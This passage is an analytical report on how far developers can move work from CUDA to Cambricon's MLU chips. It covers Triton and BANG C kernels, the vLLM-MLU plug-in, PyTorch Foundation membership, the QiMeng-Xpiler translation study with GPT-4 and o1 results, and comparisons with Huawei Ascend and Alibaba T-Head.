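There is less evidence that Cambricon chips support TileLang, another Python-based kernel language. DeepSeek released TileLang kernels with V3.2-Exp, which gave Cambricon an obvious chance to use them. Cambricon instead describes writing operators in Triton to get the model running quickly, and fused operators in BANG C to make it fast. A TileLang compiler for the MLU may still exist, but Triton looks like the safer choice for a new project.

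Machine Heart reports that Cambricon still used BANG C to write the attention and grouped matrix multiplication kernels for DeepSeek-V4, though it again used Triton for quick porting. Cambricon also built Torch-MLU-Ops, a library of fused operators. Other developers can use these kernels and operators without knowing BANG C.

### Serving language models with vLLM

vLLM is an open-source program for serving language models, which means keeping a model loaded and answering requests from many users at once. It originally kept the code for every brand of chip in one place. Each brand needed its own version of several components, and this made the program harder to maintain, as vLLM's developers explained when they introduced a plug-in system with Huawei's Ascend team. The plug-ins vLLM's *Installation* page describes are all outside the main repository, and chip makers maintain their own.

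Cambricon released the source code of its plug-in, vLLM-MLU, on 29 September 2025. The next day a GitHub user from the project, a120092009 (2025), added it to the list of plug-ins in vLLM's documentation. This change added no MLU code to vLLM itself.

To use the plug-in, a developer installs the ordinary version of vLLM, without support for any particular chip, and then installs vLLM-MLU. The sample script for generating text contains nothing specific to the MLU, but it fails as written because the last line uses `sys[1]` instead of reading the model's path from `sys.argv`.

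Cambricon's example runs DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on 32 cards in four servers. It limits each request to 40,000 tokens and turns off both compilation and prefix caching, which saves work when several requests begin with the same text. These are cautious settings for a model that had come out the same day. The guide uses vLLM 0.9.1, which was more than three months old by then, although vLLM usually has a new release every few weeks. For DeepSeek-V4, Cambricon added support for low-precision numbers and more ways of dividing a model among cards.

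The plug-in's source is public, but it needs Cambricon's PyTorch container, and the guide tells readers to contact the company for the complete environment. LMDeploy, another program for serving models, is easier to try if you already have a card, because its developers have published a container image. According to LMDeploy's *Cambricon* guide, using it on Cambricon chips is almost the same as using it on CUDA. The user sets the device type to `camb` and, when using more than one card, must manually start Ray, a program that coordinates work across cards and servers.

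### A seat at the PyTorch Foundation

Cambricon became a Platinum member of the PyTorch Foundation on 8 September 2026. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation and hosts projects including PyTorch, vLLM and DeepSpeed. Each Platinum member gets one seat on the Governing Board and one on the Technical Advisory Council, according to the Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026). Alibaba Cloud has the same rights, as does Huawei, which joined in 2023.

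Chinese coverage treated this as very important. 新智元's *刚刚，寒武纪拿下PyTorch最高席位，与英伟达同桌* (2026) says, I think wrongly, that the board decides which hardware PyTorch supports first and which features go into its main code.

The board handles matters such as the budget and membership, and the council gives technical advice. PyTorch's maintainers decide what goes into its code, and they hold that role as individuals, so a company can't get it by joining the foundation. Changes from Cambricon's engineers still have to pass the usual review. The seats should help them hear about plans early and argue for the needs of chips like theirs.

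The code that Cambricon has already contributed probably matters more to developers. 新智元 lists seven parts of PyTorch that Cambricon has worked on, including `torch.compile`, distributed computing and the profiler. The company's policy is to submit changes to PyTorch's main code instead of keeping them in a private copy. Review can take months, but once the changes are accepted, Cambricon doesn't have to reapply them after every release, as it had to with CATCH's patches. Much of this work is meant to help any outside chip. Wei Li, a Cambricon engineer, was due to speak about it at the foundation's Shanghai conference that week.

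The MLU adapter is still a separate package, so an ordinary installation of PyTorch can't use an MLU. The Linux Foundation's announcement also doesn't mention adding MLUs to the machines on which PyTorch tests its code. Without such tests, a change to PyTorch can break torch_mlu, and Cambricon has to find the problem itself. Huawei is further along. Its head of open source, Fred Li, calls Ascend "the first additional platform in PyTorch", but three years after Huawei joined, he says it is still working towards native release and distribution of Ascend support.

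## How much work is it to leave CUDA, and how well does the result run?

Changing the device names in a PyTorch script is quick. Porting code that uses CUDA directly, such as custom kernels or C++ programs that call cuDNN, takes much more work. For teams with a lot of this code, choosing a chip that isn't compatible with CUDA increases the workload by orders of magnitude, according to the white paper *国产 AI 芯片软件生态白皮书*.

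There is little hard evidence on how much work that is for an MLU. The best comes from *QiMeng-Xpiler* (Dong, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a program of the same name that translates kernels from one chip's language to another's. Four of the 14 authors, including Cambricon's founder, Chen Tianshi, list Cambricon as an affiliation.

### Translating kernels automatically

The test used 21 common operators, from ReLU to self-attention, in eight sizes each, giving 168 cases for every pair of languages. The programs were 7 to 214 lines long. The four platforms were an Nvidia A100 with CUDA C, an AMD MI200 with HIP, an Intel CPU with special deep learning instructions, and an MLU with BANG C. A translation counted as correct if it passed a set of tests.

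Dong and colleagues compared their program with two OpenAI language models, GPT-4 and o1, which had to translate each kernel in one go. Only some of the prompts included a few sample translations.

| Method | CUDA C to BANG C | CUDA C to HIP | BANG C to CUDA C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 0% | 82.7% | 0% |
| o1, no examples | 0% | 82.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, with examples | 7.7% | 96.4% | 6.5% |
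| o1, with examples | 48.2% | 98.2% | 10.1% |
| QiMeng-Xpiler without its solver | 54.2% | 98.2% | 77.4% |
| QiMeng-Xpiler | 91.7% | 100% | 95.8% |

These figures follow the paper's results table. A passage in the text credits o1 with GPT-4's 7.7%.

Much of the translation from CUDA to HIP is renaming, because AMD designed HIP to look like CUDA. Even AMD's own converter, which only applies fixed rules, got 85.7% right. BANG C needs a different program structure, and the models' training data also contained far less of it. o1 was even worse at translating code out of BANG C than into it (last column), which matters to anyone worried about depending on Cambricon instead of Nvidia.

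The models made three kinds of error, involving parallelism, memory and instructions. In one parallelism error, GPT-4 calculated the wrong starting address for a core's share of the data. In a memory error, it failed to put the second matrix of a matrix multiplication in WRAM, where the MLU needs it. In an instruction error, it correctly replaced a loop with a vector instruction but set it to process 1,024 numbers instead of 2,309.

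With examples in the prompt, about half of GPT-4's translations compiled, but most of those gave wrong results. Of these wrong programs, 97% had parallelism errors and 94% had instruction errors, but fewer than 3% had memory errors. The compiler presumably catches most misplaced data, whereas a wrong address or length can go unnoticed until someone checks the output. A similar share of o1's translations compiled (51.8%), but nearly all of those were correct.

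QiMeng-Xpiler also uses GPT-4, but splits the translation into small steps. It might first turn the CUDA threads into ordinary loops, then divide the loops among the MLU's cores, move the data into NRAM and WRAM, and finally replace inner loops with vector instructions. At each step, a search engine finds the relevant parts of Cambricon's manual, GPT-4 rewrites the code, and QiMeng-Xpiler tests the result.

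If a test fails, QiMeng-Xpiler finds the faulty lines and passes them to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of mathematical conditions. Here it searches for the loop limits, positions and lengths that make the new code equivalent to the old. The solver raised the share of correct translations from 54.2% to 91.7%. Asking the model to debug its own code instead raised the share only to 54.8%.

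QiMeng-Xpiler also tries different step orders and data block sizes, and keeps the fastest version. Translating six typical operators into BANG C took between 1.2 and 7.8 hours, and 3.7 hours on average. Across four language pairs, the translated programs ran at 0.78 times the speed of the chip makers' own libraries on average, and at most twice as fast. This average includes results on Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips, so it is only weak evidence of performance on the MLU.

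The choice of operators makes the task look easier than it usually is. People need to port unusual kernels, but most of the 21 operators are standard ones, such as convolution and Softmax, which a Cambricon customer would call from CNNL.

### Six days or thirty

Deformable attention, an operator used in some vision models, was unusual enough to be a fair example from the test. It uses a few selected points in an image instead of all of them, and takes about 200 lines of code with nested loops and many conditions. Dong and colleagues asked two software engineers (the senior coders) and two master's students (the juniors) to write it by hand and then with QiMeng-Xpiler.

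| | MLU, starting from CUDA C | Nvidia GPU, starting from Intel code |
|---|---|---|
| Senior coder, by hand | About 6 days | About 1 day |
| Junior coder, by hand | About 30 days | About 3 days |
| Senior coder, with QiMeng-Xpiler | 4.5 hours + 0.5 hours of repair | 2.1 hours |
| Junior coder, with QiMeng-Xpiler | 4.5 hours + 3 hours of repair | 2.1 hours |

The MLU version took six times as long as the GPU version for a senior coder, and ten times as long for a junior. The ratios are rough, because only four people took part and the two jobs started from different source code. Dong and colleagues also don't report how much BANG C the coders already knew, and someone who has used CUDA for years will be slower in BANG C at first.

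The paper claims that QiMeng-Xpiler makes programmers up to 96 times as productive. This figure compares the junior coder's 30 days with 7.5 hours using the tool, and it counts every day as 24 hours. With eight-hour working days, the saving is 32-fold for the junior and about 10-fold for the senior. But 4.5 of the 7.5 hours are computing time. The senior coder's own work fell from six days to half an hour, so the saving in labor is large even if the published multiplier is wrong.

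The automatic translation of this operator didn't work until the coders fixed it, because the operator's conditions were too complicated for GPT-4 to turn into vector instructions and for the solver to repair. The fixed version ran at 69% of the speed of the senior coder's handwritten one, and the junior coder's handwritten version ran at 50%. A company that runs the kernel all day on thousands of cards would probably still pay for the senior coder's six days of work.

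### Stronger models, mostly on Huawei's chips

GPT-4 and o1 are now old models, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the BANG C test with a 2026 model. The closest evidence is about Huawei's Ascend chips. Their software platform, CANN, is the counterpart to NeuWare, and its kernel language, AscendC, poses similar problems to BANG C. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and Su, 2026) explains that programmers have to control the memories, the size of each block of data and the timing of the chip's units themselves.

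In *MultiKernelBench* (2025), a test with 285 tasks on each of three platforms, language models had more compilation errors in AscendC than in CUDA or Google's Pallas because they handled vector computation, data transfers and memory management poorly. Claude Sonnet 4, the best model in the test, solved 164 of the 855 tasks on its first attempt.

Results improved quickly when researchers gave the models more help. In *AscendCraft* (2026), the model first writes in a simpler language, and the system then translates the result into AscendC. On tasks from the same benchmark, 98.1% of its kernels compiled, 90.4% were correct, and 46.2% ran at least as fast as PyTorch's standard operators. *AscendKernelGen* (2026) trained a model on the reasoning behind real Ascend kernels. With ten attempts per task, the share of complex kernels that compiled rose from 0% to 95.5%, and 64% worked correctly.

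The 0% result on BANG C was probably due more to missing training material than to a permanent barrier. Cambricon could close much of the gap with a similar system, although it has published less code to train on than Huawei has.

Making a correct kernel fast is still difficult. *AscendGYM* (November 2026) tests how well AI agents can speed up 48 working Ascend kernels from real language model workloads. The first 17 tasks remained challenging for the leading models.

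Developers can also avoid BANG C by writing operators in Triton, for which Cambricon has a compiler. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (2025) reports that an agent at Meta used Triton to write PyTorch operators for the company's own AI chip, MTIA. Of the operators it attempted, 481 (84.7%) passed all their tests, but the agent's developers did not try to make them fast. Triton code also doesn't always transfer well between chips. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested models and agents on six makes of chip and found that success on one could carry over poorly to another. Two of the six makes are anonymous, and Cambricon is not among the four named.

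### Which models run on MLUs?

Cambricon has a good record of supporting Chinese models quickly, at least for inference. It announced support for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and DeepSeek-V4 on the day each was released. In its 2026 interim report, Cambricon lists GLM, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax as model families its inference software supports.

The report's wording on training is weaker. It says Cambricon "continued" to adapt and optimise DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Hunyuan, and made training more efficient for some of them. This doesn't mean that DeepSeek or Alibaba trained their models on MLUs, since a customer might only be fine-tuning a finished model on its own data.

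Cambricon's list of supported models gives no speeds, such as tokens per second on a given number of cards. There also seems to be no public independent measurement of a current large language model on an MLU. The available figures, including the Triton results and those in the QiMeng-Xpiler study, all come from Cambricon or from researchers who work with it. The speed of a supported model could therefore be anywhere from competitive with Nvidia to barely usable.

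The white paper, led by Hunan University with partners including Zhipu, the company behind GLM, gives an outside opinion, not a measurement. It describes NeuWare as fairly mature for inference, especially for computer vision, but weaker for training. It considers NeuWare suitable for businesses that run large volumes of inference on models whose operators rarely change. Teams that keep changing a large model's structure during training should expect more engineering work.

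That was in November 2025, and training on Cambricon's chips may have improved since. According to 华尔街见闻's *寒武纪上半年营收、净利双双翻倍* (2026), Cambricon reports that unnamed internet companies have expanded their use of its chips for large-scale training.

### What sales can tell us

Cambricon's revenue reached 6.0 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier, and its net profit was 2.3 billion. The company attributes the growth mainly to large financial and internet companies, and reports new customers in retail, who use the chips for jobs such as counting shoppers. 金融界's *净利同比翻倍+Q2环比增28%！寒武纪上半年大赚23.11亿* (2026) adds that large internet firms and government clouds are deploying Cambricon's new 690 chip in large numbers, but doesn't name them or cite a source.

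Sales on this scale are strong evidence that NeuWare works, but weaker evidence that it's easy to use. Big internet companies have engineers who can rewrite kernels, and Cambricon has a strong reason to send its own people to help them. 华尔街见闻 attributes much of Cambricon's success in China to government policy and demand for domestic technology, and considers its software ecosystem less complete than those of the leading foreign companies. A customer that can't get enough Nvidia chips may accept months of porting that it would otherwise refuse.

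Cambricon is putting more people on the problem, increasing its research and development staff from 792 to 1,007 in a year. Research and development spending rose by 30% to 702 million yuan, but revenue grew much faster, so the share spent on research and development fell from 18.8% to 11.7%. Inventory reached 8.2 billion yuan, 45% of the company's assets. That could be stock for the next large orders, or a problem if demand weakens.

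### Complaints

Developers have published few detailed complaints about NeuWare, but this may reflect how few of them discuss it in public. According to the white paper, Cambricon's forum has hundreds of topics and replies, compared with hundreds of thousands on Nvidia's. Most of Cambricon's documents also require registration. A developer who hits a strange error is more likely to write to Cambricon's support team than to find the answer with a search engine.

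Complaints about Chinese chips in general are easier to find. In a June 2026 statement quoted in Global Times' *China launches 'yisuan computing ark' full-stack platform* (2026), the Computer Network Information Center, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that many scientific and industrial programs were hard to run efficiently on domestic systems. The center was launching a tool to solve this problem, so it had some reason to stress it.

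The most useful account from users is again about Huawei. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes how a team moved two systems to Ascend, one for evaluating language models' values and one for testing medical vision models. The move was "far from a recompile". The team met many failures and hard limits in the chip, the compiler, the operator library and the inference plug-in, and the vendor had documented few of them. NeuWare has the same layers and fewer public users, so I expect MLU customers to have similar trouble.

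### How Alibaba and Huawei do it

Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, chose compatibility with CUDA. Its compiler accepts CUDA C and C++ code up to version 12.9. Developers can keep their old build commands because a wrapper converts calls to Nvidia's compiler into calls to T-Head's, according to Alibaba's compiler guide. In July 2026, T-Head opened the source code of its whole software stack, SAIL. T-Head claims that programmers can adapt SAIL to a mainstream AI framework in less than seven days (Cao, 2026, *Alibaba targets Nvidia’s dominant software ecosystem with open-source AI stack*).

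This compatibility has gaps. Kernels that launch other kernels fail at run time, and some instructions for controlling the cache don't compile. Newer Nvidia instructions may compile and then fail because T-Head's chip has no hardware for them. The guide's list of number formats for matrix instructions leaves out 8-bit floating point, which DeepSeek uses to save memory and time. Ordinary CUDA code should need little work to port, but the fastest kernels for recent Nvidia chips often depend on these features.

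Huawei, like Cambricon, has its own programming language, but it has done more to attract outside developers. It opened CANN's source code in 2025. In October 2026, DeepSeek and Huawei released open-source programming tools for Ascend, including computation and communication libraries and support for TileLang (Uko, 2026, *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*). Cambricon keeps the source code of CNNL and CNCC private and has no comparable tools from a leading model developer. The number of independent benchmarks for Ascend kernels also suggests that Huawei has a much larger research community.

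### Is a separate language worth it?

The case for CUDA compatibility is mostly about existing code. Moore Threads' customers can often replace the names of Nvidia's libraries in a build script, recompile, and fix the few functions that differ. Moving the same code to BANG C means rewriting every kernel. New research is also usually released as CUDA code, so the rewriting continues. Gao and colleagues point out that each new family of models brings new forms of attention, which somebody has to fit to Ascend's memories and computing units. Cambricon's MLU chips need the same work.

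A separate language gives chip designers freedom, and it can also make some programs shorter and easier to tune. In the QiMeng-Xpiler study, matrix multiplication took 15 lines in BANG C and 26 in CUDA C. For one matrix size, there were 10 versions to try when tuning it for the MLU and 150 for the GPU. But the advantage depends on the operator. ReLU took 18 lines in BANG C and 7 in CUDA C, and deformable attention took 191 in BANG C and 139 in CUDA C.

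Kernels written in a language other than CUDA can still run well. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) compares Huawei's implementation of an attention operator with DeepSeek's on an Nvidia H800. Huawei's kernel used 65.4% of its chip's computing power, and DeepSeek's used 66.7%. When memory was the bottleneck, Huawei's used 84.1% of the available bandwidth and DeepSeek's used 89.6%. These are Huawei's measurements, and they show how well each kernel uses its chip, not which chip is faster. Still, they suggest that skilled engineers can get most of the performance out of hardware that has its own language.

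Such engineers are scarce, and many of them work for Cambricon rather than for its customers. If a model needs an operator that Cambricon hasn't written, the model's developers have to wait for Cambricon to write it, learn BANG C, or have an AI agent try to write it. A T-Head customer can start by compiling the CUDA version.
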